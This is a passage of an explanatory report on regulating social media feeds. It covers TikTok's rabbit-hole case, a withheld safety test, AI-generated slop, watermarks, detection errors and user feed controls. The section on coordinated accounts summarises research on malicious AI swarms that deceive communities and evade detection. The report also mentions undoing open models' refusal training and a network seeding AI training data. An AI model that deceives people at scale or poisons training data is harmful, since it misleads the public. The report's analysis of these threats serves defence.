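The Commission says TikTok did not adequately assess how its algorithm may lead users into rabbit holes, although the company had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments. Isola's analysis of the 2025 assessment supports this criticism. TikTok gave a single set of ratings to a broad category of risks that includes extended use, repeated exposure and dangerous challenges. It rated the overall risk as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. Part of its evidence was the removal of videos that broke its rules on self-harm, suicide and dangerous challenges. Since dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows, removal figures are not evidence of whether it works.

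The Commission also found TikTok's safeguards ineffective:

| Safeguard | The Commission's preliminary view |
|---|---|
| Dispersion | It does not sufficiently reduce how often the feed recommends similar content |
| Refreshing the feed | It helps only briefly |
| "Not interested" button | It stops working after a while, because the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of the user's choice |

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences and stop using viewing time to choose recommendations. It also wants TikTok to make its controls easier to find and use, and to test the algorithm regularly.

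Ignoring viewing time would be the most far-reaching change, because TikTok gets this signal from every video, including those that users neither like nor comment on. Without it, the feed might become worse at finding harmless things that people enjoy. TikTok could instead ignore viewing time only for sensitive subjects. It would then need a reliable way to recognise those subjects, but it already needs one for dispersion.

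TikTok called the finding "fundamentally inaccurate" and said the Commission had distorted how the platform works, according to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026). The company also said it had a strong record of protecting users and gave them "direct and intuitive control over their content experience". Independent testers could check the claim about control by tapping "not interested" on several grief videos, continuing to watch as before, and counting the grief videos in their feeds a week later.

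The finding is preliminary. TikTok can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### A protection withheld in testing

In 2021, TikTok changed its algorithm to stop users from being flooded with harmful material. It kept about 10% of its American users, some 15 million people, on the old version to test whether the safer feed reduced "stickiness", users' tendency to keep using the app. The test lasted up to a year, according to *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026), which summarises reporting by Bloomberg.

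Bloomberg's reporting draws on a confidential document that TikTok wrote in March 2023, after Bloomberg Businessweek asked about teenagers' safety. In it, TikTok reviewed the account of a 16-year-old from New York who died by suicide in February 2022. He was in the control group, which still had the old version, and TikTok wrote that its protections "did not take effect on this user by design".

The review covered the 7,563 videos he saw in his last two weeks, an average of 540 a day. Of these, 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles and were within TikTok's rules. Almost 10% broke the rules.

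These figures show how little removal can do to stop repetition. If TikTok had deleted every rule-breaking video and put nothing in its place, about 81% of the remaining videos would still have had those themes. A review of one account cannot establish that the feed caused his death, or what he would have watched and how he would have felt with the protection.

TikTok told Bloomberg that it continued to invest in detecting and removing content that violates its rules (quoted in Reddick, 2026, *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*), but this does not address the 73%. Reddick also reports that US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked the company why it had included minors in control groups.

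In October 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, added the test to an existing lawsuit against TikTok. She argued that the company had given users in such tests an experience that it had "made less safe by design". TikTok confirmed in a court filing that some users in its tests may continue to receive "the original experience", according to *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026). The company denied that the tests make the platform less safe for those users, and said most companies regularly test new features.

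The two sides are using different comparisons. Users in the control group lost nothing compared with their own feeds before the change, but compared with the other 90% of users, they went without a protection that TikTok had already built. A company may not know in advance whether a protection works, and it needs some comparison to find out. But TikTok was confident enough in this one to give it to most of its users, and measuring the effect on engagement is a weak reason to withhold it from teenagers for up to a year.

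Tech Times UK's *TikTok Gave Kids Fake 'Placebo' Safety Buttons in Twisted Tests* (2026) reports that New York State also alleges in its lawsuit that TikTok gave some children and teenagers "placebo" safety features, which did not work, in 2023 experiments that measured engagement and advertising revenue. TikTok disputes the allegations. Carville and Mekelburg's account covers the withheld protection but not the placebos, so there is less public evidence for them.

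A dummy button could separate the effect of better recommendations from that of feeling in control, much as a placebo separates the effect of a medicine from that of taking a pill. But unlike participants in a drug trial, who have agreed to take part, a teenager might press the button without knowing about the experiment. That teenager would have reason to think the feed will improve, and might not look for other help. The number of people who adopt a control is a common but weak way to judge it, because even a button that does nothing can have many users. Isola observes that TikTok measures its user tools this way.

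### Judging a protection against repetition

The number of people who receive a protection can matter more than its strength. Suppose an optional tool halves repeated exposure for the 2% of minors who turn it on, while a default cap reduces exposure by a third for everyone outside a 10% control group. If all minors start with the same exposure, the tool prevents 1% of the total and the cap prevents 30%. A small group may actually have most of the exposure, so the platform should also report whether the cap reaches the users with the longest runs of harmful material.

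A protection should also last. A reset or a "not interested" tap can seem to work if the tester examines only the next ten videos. The tester should keep watching as before and count the harmful videos again after a day and after a week. A cap should be tested again whenever the platform changes its ranking system, because the system might still show more of the subject if the cap stopped working.

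The most useful measure is what the user sees, such as the number of videos on the subject each day and the most shown in a row. Removals, button presses and time spent on the app do not measure this. Even a large fall in repetition would not show that grieving teenagers feel better, so the platform would still have to compare their wellbeing with that of similar teenagers without the cap. This test would be easier to defend than TikTok's if it were short and ended early once the teenagers with the cap were clearly doing better.

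## Limiting the spread of AI-generated content and fake accounts

A cap on repetition applies to a sad video whether a person or an AI model made it. Generative AI also creates a volume problem, because one person can now produce thousands of posts or run hundreds of accounts that seem to belong to different people.

Developers cannot filter what people make with downloaded copies of open models. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, adds that users can undo the training that makes such a model refuse requests. The best open models have tended to trail the best closed ones by six months to a year, but Rescorla thinks they are often good enough to make convincing fakes.

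A platform can still act on that output, and a simple identity helps to compare its options:

reach = items × share recommended × views per item

Suppose people upload 10,000 AI-generated items, the feed recommends 5% of them, and each recommended item gets 20,000 views, for a total of 10 million views. If the platform cut the recommended share to 1%, the total would fall to 2 million. If instead half the items came from a hosted model and its developer blocked all of them, the total would fall only to 5 million, and it would fall less if the people making them switched to an open model.

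AI-generated items are cheap to make, so their makers could also erase the platform's gain by uploading 50,000 items instead of 10,000, which would bring reach back to 10 million. The average also hides differences in views between items. Suppose 100 of the 500 recommended items get 80,000 views each and the other 400 get 5,000 each. If the platform catches only those 400, the recommended share falls to 1%, but the reach is still 8 million. A platform should therefore report both how many items it caught and how many views it prevented.

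### How much AI-generated material feeds carry

In June 2026, the video-editing company Kapwing reported that 59% of the videos TikTok showed to a new account were "AI slop", meaning cheap, low-quality AI-generated material. That is three times the rate on YouTube Shorts, according to *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (Constantin, 2026). Among more than 10,000 TikTok videos that Kapwing examined in 20 categories, slop was most common in children's videos, such as cartoons, followed by science and education, health and history, according to Monitor's *TikTok kaže trikrat več UI-brozge kot YouTube*.

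A new account has no history, so these figures describe what TikTok shows before it has learned a user's tastes. Established users may see much less slop, or more if they watch it to the end.

AI-generated text is hard to count. *Can social media platforms survive the flood of AI content?* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites an estimate by Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI text, that 41% of LinkedIn posts showed signs of AI generation. But posts that people wrote themselves and tidied up with a chatbot may show these signs too. The estimate also doesn't measure deception, since a polished job announcement need not mislead anyone.

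### Provenance data and watermarks

Provenance data, which is attached to a file, records how the file was made and edited. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and its records are called Content Credentials. A camera, editing program or image generator adds a statement of what it did and signs it with a cryptographic key. Other software can then check whether anyone has altered the statement.

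A picture with a valid signature can still be misleading, because a genuine camera can record a staged scene. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of C2PA, stresses that the standard was not designed to determine authenticity. The standard's check on the file also leaves out some parts of it.

A missing C2PA record is even weaker evidence of whether a photo is authentic. Rescorla notes that iPhones do not add C2PA data and that, among Google's phones, only the newest do. Any later edit also breaks the signature unless the editing program adds its own. A platform that treated every unsigned photo as suspect would therefore penalise most honest photographers. Signing also creates a privacy risk, since Content Credentials can include when and where someone took a picture, which could expose a person who films police violence.

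A watermark is a hidden signal in the image, sound or text itself. It holds less information than a signed record but usually survives more copying and editing. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends using both, so that the watermark can lead back to the full record if the attached data is lost. Google already watermarks images from its Nano Banana model, and Anthropic has set out how it will mark text from Claude, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*.

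Watermarks work best when users are not trying to deceive anyone, because determined users can remove them. Content from open models may never have had one. A watermark is good evidence that AI was involved, but platforms can infer little from its absence.

A platform can test the system by uploading marked files and checking what happens to the marks. In October 2025, a Washington Post reporter did this with a video made with OpenAI's Sora, posting it to eight platforms. All eight removed its Content Credentials, according to *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to see.

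In a larger audit the same month, Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them (33%). In Indicator's second audit, of more than 200 items, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved.

The second audit was an easy test because it used files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, which had all promised to mark their output. Some of the failures began with the generators. Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to files made with meta.ai, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee.

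### Detection and its false alarms

If content carries no mark showing that AI made it, a platform has to judge the content itself. It can compare an image's fingerprint, a short code calculated from the image, against a database of known fakes. This finds only copies, so for new material the platform needs a classifier, a model that estimates how likely it is that AI made an item.

A classifier's usefulness depends on how common AI-generated items are among those it checks. Suppose it catches 90% of AI-generated posts and wrongly flags 2% of genuine ones. The table shows the results for a million posts.

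| | 20% are AI-generated | 1% are AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated posts | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 180,000 | 9,000 |
| Genuine posts wrongly flagged | 16,000 | 19,800 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 92% | 31% |

The first rate is close to what Kapwing found on YouTube Shorts. The second might be realistic for eyewitness photos of a flood, where mistakes matter more. Most of the people the same classifier flagged there would have posted real photos.

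This hypothetical classifier may also be unrealistically accurate. Rescorla says that the best available detectors have extremely high error rates, and expects people who want to avoid detection to keep finding ways to do so.

Successful appeals reveal some false alarms, though many people never appeal. Fakes that the classifier misses go unreported if nobody recognises them. A platform can estimate both kinds of error with a test set of posts whose origin it knows, as long as it keeps adding output from newly released open models. Otherwise, the classifier may score well on the test while missing most fakes made with newer models.

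Because flags are unreliable, platforms should base their response on how much harm a mistake could do. A doubtful flag might justify asking the author how they made a photo, but not removing the photo during a flood.

### What labels tell people

Platforms have largely relied on creators to disclose their use of AI (The Star, 2025), but creators don't always do so. One unlabelled TikTok video appeared to have audio of Donald Trump berating his cabinet over documents about Jeffrey Epstein. More than 3 million people viewed it within days.

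Labels can also wrongly suggest that AI made a person's work. Meta changed its "Made by AI" tag to "AI Info" after photographers complained that the original appeared on pictures they had only edited in Photoshop, which adds Content Credentials automatically (The Verge). The new wording is less insulting but less informative. A label could instead distinguish items AI made entirely from items it only partly changed. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of how to credit AI use in feeds, defines these categories separately.

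In research cited by The Washington Post, Arosha Bandara and Dilrukshi Gamage found that labelling content as AI-generated was effective at informing people that it was fake. But these labels may also make people doubt true content. In experiments published in 2024 with almost 5,000 American and British participants, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi labelled some news headlines as AI-generated. Participants rated those headlines as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false".

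An AI label doesn't replace a correction such as a Community Note. It would somewhat reduce trust in an accurate vaccine leaflet that a charity translated with AI, and it wouldn't appear on a lie written by a person. If platforms label only some AI-generated content, readers who often see labels may assume that an unlabelled fake is genuine. Platforms could test for this by also asking readers whether unlabelled items seem genuine.

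Platforms also have mixed motives. *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes them trying to limit AI content while encouraging people to use AI.

### The EU's labelling rules

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the systems' output in a form that software can read. Systems already on the market by that date had until 2 December to comply, so the requirement now covers them too (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

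Professional users of these systems must separately label deepfakes with a label people can see. They must also label AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed its substance or an editor controls its publication. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The visible-label duty doesn't apply to personal use, such as when someone makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The law firm William Fry says the rules fully cover open-source AI systems but may not cover companies that supply only the underlying model. The Commission's guidelines only encourage those companies to build marking into the model.

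Article 50 of the AI Act applies to those who provide or use AI systems, so the EU relies on the DSA to regulate distribution. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that the DSA compels platforms to reduce the spread of illegal synthetic content. Both laws now cover sexual deepfakes. Since 2 December, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and the DSA still requires platforms to deal with images that people make anyway.

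A voluntary code sets out ways to comply with the marking and labelling duties. By 18 November 2026, it had 266 signatories, according to the European Commission. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the part about marking, but neither TikTok nor X was on the list. Companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply with the duties.

### Reducing recommendations and slowing sharing

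A platform can reduce reach without removing anything. Each of these measures affects some honest users.

| Measure | How it works | Cost to honest users | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower ranking | The platform multiplies a suspect item's score by, say, 0.5 | People who use AI to translate or edit may lose part of their audience | Views of suspect items barely fall |
| Exclusion from recommendation | Followers can still see the item, but the feed offers it to no one else | A wrongly excluded author may lose most new readers without knowing why | Near-copies keep getting recommended, or many appeals succeed |
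| Limits on new accounts | A new account can post only a few times a day, or gets no recommendations at first | Newcomers struggle to be heard, including witnesses who join during a crisis | Similar material starts coming from older accounts |
| Sharing friction | The app asks people to pause or confirm before they share | Urgent and accurate warnings also travel more slowly | People dismiss the prompt and share as before |

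Demoting everything that creators declare as AI-generated can discourage disclosure, because honest creators lose views while those who hide their use of AI don't. A platform can avoid this by basing demotion on evidence of deception or mass production. It should also monitor the disclosure rate, since a sudden fall may mean that creators have learned not to disclose.

In the reach calculation, makers responded to a lower recommended share by uploading five times as many items. Limiting how much new accounts can post makes this harder. If each account can post only five items a day, posting 50,000 items in a day takes 10,000 accounts. Creating and running that many accounts costs money and gives the platform more chances to notice them.

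Adding friction to sharing, such as a prompt, can have a large effect because shares lead to more shares. As a hypothetical example, suppose each share of a false post leads to 0.9 further shares on average. One initial share then produces ten in total (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). If a prompt reduces the average to 0.8, a cut of one ninth, the total halves to five. A prompt that people see every day may soon lose its effect, so a platform could limit prompts to posts that are spreading unusually fast from accounts with little history.

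### Finding accounts that act together

Fake accounts that all post the same message within a minute are easy to spot, but language models let each account write differently.

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn about groups of AI-controlled accounts that work towards a shared goal. In their definition, the accounts in a malicious swarm keep lasting identities and memories, vary their tone and content, adapt to people's reactions and need little human supervision. The swarm can also work across several platforms. Its accounts could join a community months before an election and slowly create the impression that most members hold a certain opinion.

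Writing in Science, Schroeder and colleagues recommend that platforms monitor live traffic for unusual coordination and let outsiders audit the results. Because this monitoring is based on how accounts behave, the platform doesn't have to decide whether their opinions are true. A fall in detections could mean either that there are fewer swarms of fake accounts or that they are better hidden. To tell the difference, they suggest testing detectors on simulated social networks that contain AI agents, where the testers know how many accounts are fake and can count how many the detector misses.

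Detection systems can mistake real people for a swarm of fake accounts, such as when trade union members paste the same message or many people start posting at once after a disaster. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that such groups are difficult to tell apart from a swarm. They want platforms to disclose promptly when they flag an account and to have a process for correcting mistakes.

They also recommend discounting fake engagement in ranking, which is gentler than a ban. Suppose a post has 5,000 likes, and 4,000 of them come from accounts that are 90% likely to belong to a swarm. The platform could count each of those 4,000 as a tenth of a like, for a total of 1,400. An honest person in the suspect group could still post and comment, but their likes would count for less. On a feed like X's, which ranks posts by predicted behaviour, the platform would also have to discount these likes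 in the model's training data.

Bridging-based ranking systems, including Community Notes, also need protection from fake accounts because they promote content that people from opposing political camps agree on. A swarm of fake accounts could join both camps and simulate that agreement.

Checking that each account belongs to a real person would make swarms of fake accounts more expensive to run. However, millions of people online have no identity documents, and dissidents and whistleblowers may need to hide their names. Hackers can also take over verified accounts. Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting people verify themselves and still post anonymously. They also suggest repeating the checks to catch stolen accounts.

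Schroeder and colleagues fear that if platforms do nothing, ranking systems and readers will respond to a flood of AI posts by relying on follower counts and existing fame, which would favour celebrities and large brands over ordinary users. They also point out that platforms have a reason to tolerate fake accounts, which inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. They therefore call for audited figures on bot traffic.

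### Whether more AI content means more harm

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. In their view, there was already far more misinformation than people wanted to read. Most people saw little of it, and the minority who looked for it could easily find plenty. They also expected more convincing or more personalised fakes to make little difference.

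They expect views per item to fall as the number of items rises. With 100,000 items instead of 10,000, the feed might still recommend 5%, but each recommended item would get 2,000 views instead of 20,000, so reach would stay at 10 million.

Schroeder and colleagues cite a finding that seems to support this view. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a campaign on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. But Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the limits of campaigns run by people, who are expensive and slow to adapt. A swarm could try to increase the other two factors by liking its own posts and testing which messages spread. They say language models have changed people's deep-seated beliefs in lab experiments, though participants can't scroll past a message as easily as they can in a feed. They also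 say the harms depend on how platforms and governments act.

Later evidence supports parts of both views. Kapwing's figures suggest that a large supply of AI material can take up much of a feed, at least for new users, which counts against the idea that extra material mostly goes unseen. But slop differs from political misinformation, and Kapwing did not measure whether the slop changed anyone's beliefs.

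*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) examined 112 pieces of suspected AI disinformation. One, a fake announcement that a Conservative MP was joining another party, received only about 2,000 views, but many more people heard about it because it came up in the news and at Prime Minister's Questions in Parliament. The fake audio of Trump, by contrast, reached millions directly. Reach is therefore a better measure of the danger than the number of fakes, provided it includes coverage outside the platform.

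Some of the harms that Schroeder and colleagues describe can occur even when very few people see the content. The "Pravda" network of pro-Kremlin websites attracts few human readers and seems to publish mainly so that AI developers will collect its articles as training data. A swarm could also drive a single journalist out of public life by sending them thousands of abusive messages, even if hardly anyone else read them.

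## Giving users control over their feeds

When a platform caps grief videos or lowers the rank of suspected slop, it makes one decision for everybody. It can also let each user make some decisions. The table lists the main kinds of user control, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Control | What the user decides | What the platform still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Topic sliders and word filters | How often a subject appears, or which words to exclude | Which subjects get a slider, and which posts belong to them |
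| Reset | When the system forgets past behaviour | What appears next, and how fast the system learns again |
| Written instruction | Any preference the user can put into words | What the words mean, how much they count and for how long |
| Feed without profiling | Whether personal data affects the order | What orders the posts instead |
| Third-party ranker | Who does the ranking | Which posts and data the outsider can use |

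The order is only rough, because a narrow control can be very hard to override. Muting a word on X works whatever the user does later. A written instruction can cover almost anything, but the recommender may give more weight to one evening of viewing.

### Topics, words and resets

TikTok's "Manage Topics" sliders cover more than ten popular subjects, such as travel, nature and sports. TikTok's *More ways to discover new content and creators you love* (2025) states that the sliders "won't eliminate any topics entirely". To remove a topic, users have keyword filters, which now use AI to catch synonyms as well. None of the slider topics TikTok names would help the grieving 15-year-old. A filter for "funeral" might, though it could also hide a bereavement charity's advice.

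Instagram's "Your Algorithm" shows people an AI-written summary of the topics behind their recommendations and lets them ask for more or less of each, or add new ones. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025), the feature began with short videos in the United States. Since June 2026, one set of choices has applied to the main feed, short videos and the Explore page, worldwide but only in English. Some posts carry a label, such as "From Running", naming the interest behind the recommendation. Search Engine Land notes that TikTok offers everyone the same generic categories, while Instagram bases each list on the person's recent activity. Instagram users can therefore find and correct wrong guesses about their interests.

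A reset is a cruder control, after which Instagram's system starts to personalise again from whatever the user does next. This may suit someone who wants a fresh start. But Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, points out that a person who removes one inferred interest may expect it to stay removed. Trattner, who researches news recommenders, describes someone who reads about an illness for two weeks while a friend waits for test results. The feed may keep showing content about the illness even after the results prove reassuring.

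### What happens to a written instruction

Meta brought Your Algorithm to Facebook on 13 October 2026, with a chatbot prompt for adding and removing interests. The controls apply to both the main feed and short videos, as Sunil (2026), in *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*, reports. An instruction goes through roughly these steps:

1. The user writes something like "keep my local newspaper, but fewer disaster videos", which is Trattner's example.
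2. A large language model interprets the request.
3. The recommender combines the result with the signals it already has. Meta says recommendations can change within the same session.
4. If the user has added a new interest, the system gives that topic extra weight for a limited period, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*.

Because of the third step, the user's instruction competes with their behaviour, and the two often contradict each other. Meta wrote in 2022 that some Facebook users like a post and then ask to see fewer posts like it.

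In the grief example, the teenager watched grief videos twice as long as others, and they made up 47% of the fourth batch. If the teenager now writes "less about grief" and the platform halves the weight of grief in every later batch, this exactly cancels the effect of the longer viewing, and grief stays at 47%. If the platform instead cuts the weight to a quarter, the share falls to 31%, then 18%, then 10%. Once the instruction expires, the share starts to climb again.

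The same sentence can keep the problem from growing, reduce it or only delay it, depending on two numbers that the user never sees. A filter wouldn't depend on those numbers, but it would also remove the grief videos that the teenager still wants.

Meta's Threads app has a more temporary version, in which a user writes a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of something. The request adjusts the feed for three days, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), and anyone who reposts it gets the same adjustment. Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, says in Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* that engaging with many of the requested posts should teach the main algorithm to keep showing them after the three days.

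A requested feed change that lasts three days is long enough for a basketball fan during the finals but too short for someone recovering from an eating disorder, who would also have to make the request publicly.

### Turning personal recommendations off

A feed without profiling does not use personal data to predict what someone wants. Article 38 of the DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one such option for each of their recommender systems. Where users can choose between several ways of ordering a feed, Article 27 requires the choice to be directly accessible. Trattner notes that neither article creates a general right to a full reset. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors do recommend complete, permanent resets and feedback with lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them when judging whether a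 platform complies with the law.

Article 38 doesn't require platforms to make a feed without profiling the default, or to show the newest posts first. A platform could rank posts by their popularity across the whole country, and a much-discussed insult about heat pumps might still come first. Switching feeds can also remove useful protections. In 2020, for example, Facebook's chronological feed carried more untrustworthy content than its usual feed.

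Australia has gone further in letting users choose what they see first. Its Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026, and users will be able to opt out of algorithmic feeds, according to Smalley (2026) in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*. Under the government's "My Feed, My Way" plan, people could have their feed open with posts from accounts they follow every time they sign in. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) explains that the vote created the legal framework and that the communications minister announced a 12-month transition. So Australians don't have the new right yet.

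The words "every time" matter because if an app returned to its recommended feed at each sign-in, a user who wanted the other feed would have to choose it again several times a day. The plan still leaves the recommended feed in place for everyone who never makes a choice.

### Letting someone else do the ranking

All these options come from the platform. Middleware is third-party software that runs on top of a platform and selects or orders its posts. The social network Bluesky has built-in support for middleware. Anyone can run a server that picks posts for a custom feed. When a user opens that feed, Bluesky requests a list of posts from the server, then fetches and displays them. One person might follow a newest-first feed of posts about heat pumps, while another chooses a feed that favours posts liked by people on both political sides. Bluesky's moderation still applies to both feeds.

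This works partly because posts, likes and follows on Bluesky are public. An outside ranker for Facebook would need to read posts that people shared only with friends, and the people who wrote them may not have agreed to that. Without the platform's help, an outsider can reorder only what the platform has already delivered, as Jahanbakhsh and colleagues did on X with their browser extension. Someone also has to pay for the server, and an operator funded by advertising would have the same reason to maximise engagement as the platform.

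### How many people use controls, and whether they work

In a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people across six countries, only a fifth said they would turn off personalised recommendations. Lisa Harrison, a lecturer in communication and media, cites the survey in Ammon News' *Amusing or addictive?* (2026) and doubts that many Australians will use their new switch for doing so. Actual use may well be lower, because saying yes in a survey is easier than finding a setting. For instance, few minors have turned on screen-time tools or break reminders.

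Companies' own figures can be hard to interpret. TikTok says that people have filtered out more than 200 million words with its keyword filters. If each person added five words, that would be 40 million people, a small share of the app's more than one billion users.

The best-known audit of whether these controls work is the Mozilla Foundation's *Does This Button Work?* (2022), which studied YouTube with 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension. The extension gave them a button for rejecting a recommendation. Depending on the volunteer's group, each press sent YouTube one of several kinds of feedback, or none. The researchers counted how many similar videos YouTube recommended afterward.

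| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

The two stronger controls let users exclude a channel or delete a video from their watch history. The two weaker ones let users express an opinion about a video. YouTube may have changed its system since then, and people who install such an extension are probably keener on controls than most. But the weak effect of "not interested" is consistent with the European Commission's preliminary view that TikTok's button stops working after a while. Netsafe, New Zealand's online safety organisation, promises users of that button in its guide *Control your scroll* that "similar videos, topics, or trends won't be recommended".

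Independent tests of the new written instructions would be more useful than either, because even if a language model interprets a request correctly, the recommender may give it little weight.

### The cost of steering a feed by behaviour

People who ignore the settings can still try to train a feed by skipping what they don't want. Shirali calculates how far ahead they would have to plan. In the earlier example, a listener wants calm music while working but finds it hard to stop listening to a distracting singer.

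Suppose, with invented numbers, that each calm recommendation is worth 1 point to the listener and each of the singer's is worth 0.8. Accepting the singer five times in a row earns 4 points. Refusing the first time earns nothing, but the service then switches to calm music, and the next four recommendations also earn 4 points. Refusal therefore pays only for a listener who looks more than five recommendations ahead. In general:

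required horizon > value of calm ÷ (value of calm − value of the singer)

The horizon gets longer as the two values get closer. If the singer is worth 0.95, the listener has to look more than 20 recommendations ahead.

If the service adds a button that takes a little effort to press, the listener loses 0.02 points by pressing it but no longer has to refuse every song by the singer, because the press reveals what kind of listener this is. With the listening times from the earlier example, the service stops favoring the singer once the listener accepts less than 40% of the time. The listener then earns about 0.3 points in the first step (0.4 × 0.8 − 0.02) instead of nothing.

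| Value of the singer | Horizon without the button | Horizon with the button |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 12.8 |

The button helps, but it does not replace restraint by the service, because a listener who presses it and then plays the singer every time is still worth more to the service as a fan.

This result assumes that there are only two kinds of content, that listeners know what each is worth to them, and that their aims stay the same throughout a session. It also assumes that the service maximises engagement and already knows how each type of user behaves. The required horizon applies only when other users' habits push the service strongly towards the singer. If enough people want calm music, even a short-sighted listener can steer. Real systems have to learn all this from noisy data, so the numbers can't be used to estimate how many videos a teenager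 would need to skip. The model's main lesson is that steering by behaviour is most burdensome when the temptation is nearly as good as what the person wants.

### What control can and cannot settle

The case for user control is partly about autonomy. An entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* observes that the main feeds of large apps now consist mostly of accounts people never chose to follow, and that people's sense of agency shrinks as software gets better at predicting them. Control also avoids imposing one decision about values on everyone. One bereaved teenager may want a grief video every day, while another may want none for a month. Neither the company nor a regulator knows which is right for whom, but a good control lets each teenager choose.

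User control works best when the person who chooses also bears the result. If a pupil asks for more videos that mock a classmate, the feed may follow the instruction perfectly, and the classmate has no setting that would stop it. Similarly, someone may ask for rumours about a vaccine and pass them on to a neighbour. Shah's imagined user, who asks for proof that political opponents are awful, would also get exactly what they wanted.

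Controls also do least for people who never open the settings, who may include those in most trouble. Trattner accepts that better controls cannot replace safe defaults. For the grieving teenager, it would be sensible to apply a cap from the start and provide a control to lower it further. An adult should probably be able to raise the cap too, but it is harder to decide whether the teenager should.

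### Testing a control before relying on it

A tester can set up two accounts with the same history, give one the instruction "less about grief", and then have both watch grief videos for longer than other videos. The second account shows whether the topic would have faded from the feed without the instruction. If both accounts are soon shown similar numbers of grief videos, behaviour has overridden the instruction. Trattner proposes continuing such tests to see whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date, and says that a pause should last as long as the platform said it would.

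The tester should also check which videos replace the ones the control removes. If videos about loneliness replace those about grief, the control has worked as described, but the teenager may be no better off. If the control lets users choose a feed, the tester should close the app, sign in again and check whether the chosen feed still opens.

The platform should report how many people still use the control a month after first trying it, with a separate figure for those whose feeds had the longest runs of harmful material. If only 2% of that group use it, the control may still be worth offering, but the other 98% need protection that doesn't depend on it.

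## Testing an intervention on real users

Two test accounts can show whether a user control changes a feed, but finding out whether the change affects what people think or feel takes an experiment on real users. Researchers randomly assign people to a changed feed or to a control group. The groups start out alike on average, so if they later differ by more than chance would explain, the feed is the likely cause.

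Many of the largest published experiments measure affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Researchers usually measure this with a feeling thermometer, a survey question in which people rate their warmth towards a group from 0 to 100. Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 35 has a gap of 40.

### Three ways to change someone's feed

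When a platform partners with outside researchers, it changes the feed on its own servers, so the change reaches phones as well as computers. The new ranking can also draw on every post the platform might have shown. *Experiments are the best kind of transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, points out that most established platforms already have the systems to run such tests. But they rarely run them with outsiders, according to *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. The company also has to agree to the test, so outsiders can study only changes it is willing to make.

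Researchers don't need permission to test a setting that the platform already offers. They can pay some people to use the recommended feed and others to use the newest-first feed. This shows how the company's real algorithm affects people, but it can't test a ranking that the company has never built. Participants may also switch back without telling the researchers.

Researchers outside a platform can use a browser extension to test their own ranking of its posts. When a participant opens the site, the extension intercepts the incoming posts, sends them to the researchers' server for scoring, and displays them in a new order. Because it normally works with posts that the platform has already delivered, it is more useful for moving hostile posts down than for finding better ones. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) note in their guide to the method, *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, that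 it can't show what would happen if whole groups of connected users got the new feed together. It also works only in a browser, so it would miss what people see in a phone app.

### Meta's experiments in the 2020 election

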